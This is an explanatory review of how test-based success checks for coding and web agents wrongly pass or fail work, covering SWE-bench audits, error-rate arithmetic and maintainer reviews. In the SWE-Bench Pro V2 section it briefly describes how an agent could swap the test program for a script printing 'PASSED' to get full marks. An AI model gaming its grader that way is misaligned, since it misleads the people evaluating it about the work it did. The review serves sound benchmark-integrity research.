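# False positives in test-based and rule-based success checks for agent tasks

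## What a success check decides and the two ways it errs

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next. A coding agent opens the files of a software project, runs commands and edits the code. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. A web agent clicks and types in a browser, either to find information, such as when a customer last bought shampoo, or to change something, such as by placing an order or deleting a review.

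Researchers run such agents on hundreds or thousands of tasks, too many for people to judge every attempt, so they usually rely on a program called a success check. The program checks what the agent produced (a patch, a text answer, or the final state of a website) against material the agent never sees, such as a set of tests or a reference answer, and returns pass or fail.

### One task from issue to verdict

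The best-known success checks for code come from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,294 tasks built from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in texts called issues. A developer answers with a pull request, a set of changes that the maintainers can merge into the project. *SWE-bench* started from about 90,000 pull requests and looked for merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. It split each of these in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the reference fix. The agent gets the issue and a snapshot of the repository (the project's files) from before the pull request, but not the hidden tests or the reference fix.

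Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe one such task from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. In the reported issue, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation is off crashes with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returns a value that Python treats as true whatever the input, so the check for imaginary coordinates always raises the error. The reference fix changes the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory instead wrote a patch that runs the check only when evaluation is on.

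To grade an attempt, the SWE-bench program resets the repository to the snapshot, installs the project and adds the hidden tests. Then it applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the program tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too, the attempt scores zero. Next the program runs the test files that the pull request had changed, and only those, and reads from the log which tests passed. The verdict depends on two lists drawn up in advance:

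- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix;
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix, and which guard existing behaviour.

An agent resolves a task only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

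CodeStory's patch passed the hidden tests, but Wang and colleagues showed that it is wrong. With evaluation off, they tried to create a point whose first coordinate really is imaginary. The reference fix correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates the invalid point because it suppresses the error instead of correcting the check that raises it. None of the task's hidden tests covers this case.

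### What the admission rule establishes

Jimenez and colleagues checked the hidden tests for every candidate task by running them twice, once on the original code and once with the reference fix in place. They kept a task only if at least one test changed from fail to pass. Later collections of coding tasks, including those for training agents, use much the same rule.

The fail-before, pass-after rule runs the success check on only two programs. It shows that a pass is possible and that the original code fails, but agents write other programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who audit a training collection called SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that the rule shows neither that every correct fix passes nor that only correct fixes pass. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, validates its own training tasks with this rule but concedes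 in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that it does not guarantee that the tests match the task. Even the original code can pass when the check runs in a new set-up. Zhang and colleagues excluded two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, because an empty patch, which leaves the code unchanged, passed them.

A second sympy task shows how little the rule requires. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives it as an example of a good task. A function crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the new line in the hidden test checks that the same text now gives the right expression. A reviewer gave the test the best possible mark, saying it covers all possible solutions. The reviewer was judging whether correct patches would pass. A patch that treated this one string as a special case, and still crashed on similar ones, would also satisfy the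 new line.

OpenAI illustrates the opposite failure with a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording they settled on in a discussion that the agent cannot read. An agent that made the setting work would resolve the issue as written but fail the test. The task still met the admission rule because the reference fix contains the developers' wording.

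Checks for web agents use stored references instead of tests. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. If a task asks a question, the check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. If it asks for an action, the check retrieves the web address, page content or stored record that the action should have produced and looks for required text. For example, when the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the check finds the latest post and passes it if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the body contains "a car in NYC".

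### Two errors, and what to divide them by

A false positive is wrong work that the check accepts, like CodeStory's patch, and a false negative is correct work that it rejects, like a working `copy` setting. Both terms assume a standard of correctness separate from the check. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it resolves the problem described in the issue and breaks no existing behaviour. This standard is looser than requiring the patch to behave exactly like the reference fix, which may do things not mentioned in the issue.

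A false positive doesn't have to involve cheating. *The Verification Horizon* treats cheating as a special case in which the agent exploits leaked information, for instance by fetching the published solution from the internet. CodeStory's patch, by contrast, passed because the tests had a gap.

These definitions give three rates that are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. The false-positive rate, *a*, is the share of wrong work that the check accepts. The false-negative rate, *b*, is the share of correct work that it rejects. The wrong share of passes is the share of *accepted* work that is wrong. Anyone who inspects only the patches that passed can estimate the wrong share of passes but not *a*, because *a* also requires a count of the wrong patches that the tests rejected.

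Take 100 patches from one agent, of which 40 are correct:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong patches | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All patches | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Here *a* is 12 out of 60, or 20%, and *b* is 4 out of 40, or 10%. Of the 48 patches that pass, 12, or 25%, are wrong.

If a stronger agent writes 80 correct patches in 100, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the tests accept 72 of the 80 correct patches and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. About 5% of those 76 passes are wrong, compared with 25% for the weaker agent, although the tests are the same. Two studies of one benchmark can therefore report very different shares of wrong passes just because they examined different agents.

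The scores are off too, and in opposite directions. The weaker agent's true success rate is 40% and its score is 48%. The stronger agent's true rate is 80% and its score is 76%. To see where the error changes sign, write *p* for the true success rate. Accepted work consists of the correct work that survives and the wrong work that slips through:

score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Subtracting *p* gives the error in the score:

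score − *p* = *a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*

This is zero when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the break-even rate. The check overstates the agent's success rate when *p* is below break-even and understates it when *p* is above. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the break-even rate is two thirds.

When an agent is at the break-even rate, its score is accurate even though some of the verdicts are wrong. If it wrote 300 patches, 200 would be correct. The tests would reject 20 of the correct patches and accept 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so 200 would still pass, but a tenth of those would be wrong.

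These errors also shrink the differences between agents. Each additional point of true success raises the score by only 1 − *a* − *b* points, here 0.7, so a true gap of 40 points between the two agents shows up as 28. The agents still rank in the correct order as long as *a* and *b* are the same for both and add up to less than 100%.

The formula also helps explain a disagreement in the literature. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that SWE-bench systematically underestimated models, and Wang and colleagues concluded a year later that its screened subset inflated models' scores. OpenAI was mainly looking for tests and set-ups that fail correct work, and Wang and colleagues for wrong patches that pass. Counting only false positives in effect sets *b* to zero, which makes the break-even rate 100%, so a study that does this can find only overstatement. Counting only false negatives sets *a* to zero and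 has the reverse effect. Both counts are needed to tell whether a given agent's score is too high or too low.

### Shares of patches and shares of tasks

Papers often also report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong solution. Neither this share nor the wrong share of passes is *a*. The audit by Zhang and colleagues gives both shares for the same data. They drew eight attempts per task from a model with 9 billion parameters and collected 1,854 distinct passing patches, of which 26.1% were false positives. The tests accepted at least one false positive on 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, or 52%, about twice the share of patches.

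The share of tasks with at least one wrong passing patch depends heavily on the number of attempts. Tasks had more than four distinct passing patches on average. More attempts can add tasks to the count but never remove any, so the share means little unless the number of attempts is also given.

The same distinction applies to false negatives. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests of 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects some correct fix. This share is not an estimate of *b*, because a test that requires one wording still accepts every correct patch that uses it, and their model solved some of these tasks some of the time.

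The 26.1% figure could be too low or too high. It counts a patch as wrong only if two language models label it incorrect and a runnable script shows that it broke existing behaviour. Patches that only leave the fix incomplete are not counted, and another 37.3% of the passing patches remained undetermined, so the true share may be well above a quarter. But when two of the researchers rechecked 15 of the counted false positives without seeing the verdicts, one agreed that the patch was wrong in only 10 cases and the other in only 12.

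Their data also give a reason not to rely heavily on fixed values of *a* and *b*. If both rates were the same for every task, wrong patches should be rare among the passes on tasks that the model passes nearly every time, as they were for the stronger agent in the example. Instead, false positives made up between 19% and 36% of the passing patches at every level of difficulty. A likely explanation is that some tasks look easy because their tests are loose. The formula still holds for averages over a given set of attempts, but a value of *a* measured on one set of tasks and one agent may not apply to another.

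These errors affect the scores that researchers use to compare agents and that developers use to advertise them. Verdicts also serve as training labels, so a false positive rewards wrong work and a false negative penalises correct work.

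## When a patch that passes is still wrong

CodeStory's sympy patch passes every hidden test, so judging it wrong requires a standard other than those tests. Researchers use several such standards, and a patch can meet one and fail another.

### Plausible and correct patches

The distinction between passing the tests and being right is older than language-model agents. Around 2010, researchers began building programs that repair other programs by trial and error. Such a tool makes many small changes to the faulty code, runs the test suite after each, and keeps any change that passes every test. GenProg, the best known of these tools, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs.

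Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind that claim. They called a patch plausible if it produces the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. Only 110 of the patches were plausible and 5 were correct. Those 5 repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

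The other 304 patches failed on the same inputs that GenProg had used to accept them, because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, not whether the image was correct. For the php language, GenProg ran the test script with the patched copy of php, so a patch that made php crash could pass.

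Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted functionality. Often one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. In one libtiff defect, a check against integer overflow raised false alarms. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. CodeStory's sympy patch similarly switches off a check instead of correcting it.

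Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to find out how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and none after they added two more tests.

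These proportions don't carry over to today's agents. Qi and colleagues concluded that a tool needs information beyond test results to write correct patches. An agent has some of that information because it reads the issue and the surrounding code. Later studies kept the word "plausible" for a passing patch.

Qi and colleagues had an advantage over those later studies because the right behaviour was clear for every defect they examined. They acknowledged that correctness may not be well defined for other defects. The right behaviour is often more open to dispute in GitHub issues.

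### Four standards of correctness

Studies of coding agents judge patches by one of four standards:

- the test standard: the patch passes the hidden tests;
- the issue standard: the patch solves the problem described in the issue and breaks no existing behaviour;
- the reference standard: the patch behaves like the reference fix;
- the merge standard: the project's maintainers would accept the patch into their code.

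The list runs roughly from the easiest standard to apply to the hardest, but a patch can meet one standard without meeting those before it. CodeStory's patch meets the test standard but fails the issue standard, while a patch that makes scikit-learn's `copy` setting work meets the issue standard but fails the test standard. OpenAI's *Separating Signal from Noise in Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions.

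Whether a patch passes also depends on which tests the benchmark runs. The SWE-bench task django-13279, from the web framework Django, concerns an older format for session data. CodeStory's patch passes the hidden tests, but Wang and colleagues found that it fails another test in the same repository. Django's developers wrote that test too, but it is in a file that their pull request did not change, so SWE-bench never runs it.

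The reference standard is attractive because one can check it by running two programs on the same inputs, without interpreting the issue. But the reference fix sometimes contains mistakes, as well as choices that the issue never mentions.

Judging a patch by whether maintainers would merge it brings in criteria that users of the program wouldn't notice, such as style and length. A merge is also weak evidence that a patch is correct. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not serve as fail-to-pass tests.

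Maintainers also leave sound work unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 pull requests from five coding agents. It links unmerged requests to incomplete fixes and failing tests, but also to workflow and timing, which are unrelated to whether the code works.

### How wrong patches get through

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, searched for gaps in the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. They made small changes to the reference fixes so that the code behaved differently, then ran the hidden tests on the results. From the tasks where such a variant passed, they sampled 77 and sorted the causes:

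| Gap in the tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| They try too few inputs | 43 |
| They never run part of the fixed code | 15 |
| They run the code but check too little of the result | 13 |
| They run in a set-up that lacks real-world conditions | 6 |

These figures describe weaknesses in the tests, and agents may not encounter those weaknesses in the same proportions. The variants also differ from the reference fix only in and around the code that the fix changed, so the method provides little evidence about patches that cause damage elsewhere.

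In the simplest case, a wrong patch passes because the tests never run the code it breaks. In django-11276, the task is to change `escape()`, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes. `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, first has to convert these codes back, so it must recognize any new form that `escape()` writes. The reference fix changes both functions, but the agent Trae changed only `escape()`. Its patch passes because the hidden tests compare the output of `escape()` with the expected text and never call `urlize()`. The patch fixes the visible symptom but can break links that depend on the conversion.

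Tests can also run the right code but check too little of what it returns. Django's `Paginator` splits a long list into pages. The fix in django-9296 lets a program loop over the pages and get a `Page` object each time, which offers more than the bare list of entries. The hidden test converts whatever is returned into a list and compares the contents. Three of the variants that Li and colleagues built return the bare data and pass, but any program that relied on the features of a `Page` object would fail with them. More test runs would not help, since the test already executes the faulty line. The test needs another assertion, a statement that compares a result with what it should be.

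In other cases the patch does what the issue asks but breaks something else. A small model wrote six distinct passing patches for pandas-50796, a task from a Python library for tabular data, and Zhang and colleagues found that five were false positives. One of the five ignores the `into` argument, which lets callers choose the type of dictionary that pandas returns. To prove such damage, Zhang and colleagues required a script that produces the same output with the original code and the reference fix, but a different output with the agent's patch. Such a script shows that the behaviour existed before and that solving the issue did not require changing it.

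Damage of this kind accounts for 11 of the 22 passing patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly incorrect in their sample. Sometimes the harmful change is unrelated to the repair. In django-15104, the agent LearnByInteract fixed the bug by removing a dictionary key safely, but it also repeated a neighbouring line, so a list now receives duplicate entries.

Finally, a patch can be right for the inputs in the tests and wrong for others. The agent may write such a patch unintentionally, by generalising too little from the example in the issue, which developers often reuse in the test. In django-11239, the fix has to pass several security settings on to a database program, but the test tries only one configuration. A patch that handled only that configuration correctly would pass.

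A program's starting state can affect whether a patch works, just as its input can. In django-12965, the original tests check a faster way of deleting records only on a newly created query. Some agents' patches work on a new query but fail on one the program has already used.

Li and colleagues also examined 66 agent patches that had passed the original tests but failed their new ones. The new tests caught 36 of these patches by using different inputs, 27 by following data through several functions, which is also necessary to catch Trae's patch, and 3 by changing the program's state first. Real agents therefore seem to often make incomplete changes across functions. However, the sample contains only patches that these tests caught, so the proportions among all wrong patches may differ.

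### Where the issue leaves a choice

In scikit-learn-14496, a clustering algorithm crashes when a user sets its `min_samples` option to a fraction. LearnByInteract's patch is wrong by the issue standard because some fractions still cause an error. The program also has to turn the fraction into a whole number of data points, either by rounding or by cutting off the decimals. The hidden tests use only inputs for which both methods give the same number. If a patch uses one method and the reference fix uses the other, that difference makes the patch wrong only if the issue or the existing code settles which method to use.

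The reference fix can even be worse than the agent's patch. In sympy-23262, the library has to write tuples, which are fixed sequences of values, as Python source text. A tuple with one value needs a comma, because Python reads `(1,)` as a tuple and `(1)` as the number 1. The reference fix adds a comma to every tuple, so it writes an empty tuple as `(,)`, which is a syntax error. LearnByInteract's patch adds the comma to a tuple with one value but not to an empty one.

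Both patches output `(1,)` correctly and pass the hidden tests. For an empty tuple, LearnByInteract's patch outputs `()`, as the original code did. Judging by the code that Wang and colleagues print, the developers' reference fix outputs `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The agent's patch therefore meets the issue standard but fails the reference standard, even though it is the reference fix that breaks existing behaviour. Only the maintainers could say whether the agent's patch meets the merge standard, and Wang and colleagues did not ask them.

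Wang and colleagues could not judge most of the differing patches they inspected as right or wrong, often because the issue was too vague.

Whether a patch resolves an issue can itself be disputed. A user of MONAI, a medical imaging library, reported that the function `ToTensor()` adds an unwanted dimension to an array that should have none. The issue identifies the operation responsible and demonstrates it with a plain integer. The hidden test also uses an integer, so a patch that repairs only arrays fails. Zhang and colleagues gave the task to two families of language models, which produced different readings of the issue. In one, the user had complained only about arrays, which would make the rejection a false negative. In the other, a patch that leaves integers broken does not solve the problem, given the stated cause and the integer example. Running more code cannot settle this, because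 the dispute is about what the user asked for rather than what the patch does.

### What maintainers would merge

One way to avoid such disputes is to let the people responsible for the code decide. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

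The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would any pull request, and accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers had no automated tests to run but knew that the patches had passed some. As allowances for the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to demand new tests.

The main comparison uses 265 patches that passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. This check is rough because METR did not choose the patches at random.

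Maintainers disagree with each other and with their predecessors, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The reviewers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68% to adjust for this, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate. METR summarized the adjusted result as showing that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, which nobody has tested. The 68% figure is also uncertain by about 13 points either way because it is based on only 47 human patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

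The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these data can't separate the effect of a strict reviewer from that of a difficult project.

Fussiness over final details does not seem to explain the gap. The maintainers also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, as a percentage, and rated about 85% of the human-written fixes at 80% or higher. When METR counted every agent patch rated at least 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test-based scores.

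The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches did not solve the issue or contained bugs, and others broke other code. Both groups are false positives by the issue standard, provided the maintainers judged them correctly without running tests. The remaining patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. Those that work are not false positives by the issue standard.

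METR breaks down the reasons for rejection only in a chart, so the text gives no exact share for functional failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

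METR's "roughly half" and Zhang and colleagues' 26.1% therefore measure different things. METR's figure includes working patches that maintainers found badly written, while Zhang and colleagues count only patches proven to damage existing behaviour. The "false positive rate" in METR's appendix is calculated from passing patches alone, so it is a different quantity from *a*.

METR stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It does not claim that the models cannot write code that maintainers would merge, and it expects better prompting to resolve many of the problems with quality and conventions. The study did not test how many of the rejected patches an agent could fix after reading the maintainers' comments.

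The data do not show whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Across the five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better or worse with reviewers than their test scores suggest.

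## What human screening of SWE-bench removed and what it left

Several of the wrong patches described above, including Trae's change to Django's `escape()`, passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers had screened all 500 of its tasks, but they were mainly looking for tests that reject correct patches.

### What OpenAI asked the reviewers

OpenAI created the subset in 2024 because it suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were hard or impossible to pass, however good the agent. It gave 1,699 randomly chosen tasks to 93 developers experienced in Python, and three of them labelled each task separately. The developers did not have to know a task's project in advance, but OpenAI gave them time to study it. It admitted only developers who passed a test based on 50 tasks its own engineers had labelled.

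Two questions in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* largely decided whether a task stayed. One asked whether an engineer could make a meaningful attempt from the issue text alone. The other asked whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. The developers answered both on a scale of severity:

| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | They accept all possible solutions |
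| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | They may reject unusual solutions |
| 2 | It is vague and ambiguous | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand | They are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three developers' labels. It dropped a task if either result was 2 or 3, or if a developer reported another major problem, so one developer could remove a task alone. This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Some tasks had both problems, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in total, including those with other major problems. From the remaining 540 or so, it selected a final set of 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

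The question about the tests appears under the heading "False Negatives". OpenAI told the developers to look for details that the tests require but the issue does not mention, such as a function name or an error message from the reference fix. It did not ask them whether a wrong patch would fail the tests. Developers could use "other major issues" to report tests that are easy to game. OpenAI's announcement gives this example, but the instructions don't mention it.

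The wording of the best label makes this easy to miss. The label is for tests that "perfectly cover all possible solutions", and the sympy test, with its single example string, received it. A test that accepted almost any patch would also qualify.

The reviewers also often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issues, well below the usual minimum of about 0.67. Oliva and colleagues then spent about 882 hours labelling 840 tasks from another collection with the same questions, and their agreement also stayed below the minimum. If reviewers disagree this much, a rule that lets any one of them remove a task will remove many sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably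 overzealous.

OpenAI's human screening reduced false negatives. With the best open-source agent software at the time, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones. The screened set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks at every level.

Lowering the false-negative rate *b* without changing the false-positive rate *a* can turn a score that is too low into one that is too high. The stronger agent in the earlier example solves 80% of its tasks correctly but scores 76%, with *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%. If screening cuts *b* to 2% and *a* stays the same, the agent scores 82.4%. Screening may therefore have contributed to OpenAI's disagreement with Wang and colleagues.

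### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

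They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

- 35.5% had "narrow" tests, which demand a particular implementation. In pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses another name fails.
- 18.8% had "wide" tests, which demand behaviour that the issue does not ask for. In sympy-18199, the developers' pull request fixed three issues and its tests check all three, but the agent receives the text of only one.
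- 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI's summary describes the 59.4% as tasks whose tests reject correct work. Narrow and wide tests are both too demanding, although "wide" can sound like "lenient". The detailed account attributes the flaws to "test design and/or problem description", so in some cases the fault may be in the issue text. Neither version counts wrong patches that pass.

The figure also does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI did not review 362 of its 500 tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research institute Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

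Agents sometimes pass these flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1, which OpenAI treats as a sign that the model was trained on the project's later history. The patch may be correct, so this problem is separate from false positives, but it also inflates scores.

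### Why an audit of failures misses false positives

Which errors OpenAI could find depended largely on which tasks it chose. In the earlier example of 100 patches, someone who examines only the 52 that the tests rejected can find all 4 false negatives but none of the 12 false positives.

Selecting whole tasks by their failures has a similar effect. The looser a task's tests are, the more often agents pass them and the less likely the task is to be selected. If tests accepted nearly every patch, o3 would have passed the task in nearly all its runs and OpenAI would have left it out of the audit. Reviewers may still notice loose tests in the tasks they do examine.

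The same selection makes false negatives look more common than they are across the benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models compare the issue with the tests for all 500 tasks, and flagged a task if both models indicated that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. They flagged 23% of all tasks, 85% of those that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, so the true share may differ somewhat from 23%, but it is probably far below 59.4%.

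Finding false positives requires examining attempts that passed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestJack* that removing unfair tasks leaves wrongly passed attempts in place. They examined 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks and judged that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. Their method cannot find false negatives because it does not cover rejected patches.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

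In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and the agent receives written requirements as well as a description of the problem. Within eight months, the share of tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reasons. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents that could access the code and run tests then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the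 two.

OpenAI sorted the defects into four categories:

| Defect | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Reject working patches built in a different way |
| Underspecified prompts | Lead to rejection for missing a requirement that an agent could not infer |
| Misleading prompts | Lead to rejection for following the instructions |
| Low-coverage tests | Accept incomplete patches |

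The first two are OpenAI's new names for "narrow" and "wide" tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the third, a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

Of the defect categories, only low-coverage tests produce false positives. The AI agents assigned this defect to 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% (about 69 tasks). OpenAI shows the other categories' shares only in a chart. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* reports that overly strict tests were the most common defect. Faros sells a competing way of grading code, but Aggarwal and Hu also list strict tests among the main causes.

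The engineers reported low coverage more than twice as often as the AI agents, which suggests that people and models apply different standards for how much a test should check. Both figures may also be too low, because the filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks it had not flagged. Like the 59.4%, both figures are shares of tasks, not of passing patches.

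### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired

A more extensive repair followed in the autumn, when Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89 in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran two audits. In one, a language model compared every task's instructions, tests and reference fix, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. In the other, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure.

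The comparison of instructions and tests flagged 161 tasks. The review of failures flagged 54, including 39 that the comparison had not flagged, because some overly strict tests become apparent only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and fails. The review flagged a task only when its tests had rejected a reasonable patch, so it could not find tasks whose tests were only too loose. The comparison could find these because the model also looked for changed behaviour that no test checks.

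Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours, about two per task, deciding whether the flags on these 200 tasks were justified. A final review of the whole set led to edits in another 340 tasks. Most of those edits changed only the files that control grading.

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
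| Requirement missing from the instructions | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Task becomes too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Insufficient tests | Incomplete patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | | 15 | 6 |

Dan and colleagues usually dealt with false negatives by changing the instructions or the grading program. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the hidden test supplies an application stored as `Sample.app` and expects the name `Sample`. The original instructions omitted the requirement to remove the `.app` ending, so agents that kept it failed. The new instructions include it. After an engineer repaired a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only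 if that solution passed.

The engineers mostly removed tasks with insufficient tests. In one such task, from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests checked only the error paths of a new cache. A patch could pass with one function that stored nothing and another that always reported finding nothing. The engineers did not write new tests for such tasks, and their only repair was to add an assertion to an existing test.

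They also removed some ways to pass without solving the task. The original program graded a patch in the environment where the agent had worked. An agent could replace the Python program there with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks without editing the project's code. The new version transfers only the patch to a clean environment and runs the tests there. This stops manipulation outside the patch, but a wrong patch can still pass if the tests don't detect the error.

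On each of the 642 remaining tasks, the reference fix passes and an empty patch fails. SWE-bench's admission rule relies on the same two cases. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, passes 638 tasks (99.4%) and fails four, so it has at most four false negatives. Its score doesn't show how many of the 638 passing patches are wrong. Because the tests hardly changed, a wrong patch that passed before will usually still pass.

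### What a looser test lets in

Dan and colleagues refused to relax a test to fit the instructions. Relaxing a test that rejects correct work can fix that problem, but it can also create false positives. The relaxed test accepts everything the old one accepted, plus some programs it rejected, so the change cannot raise the false-negative rate or lower the false-positive rate. How much the false-positive rate rises depends on how many of the newly accepted programs are wrong.

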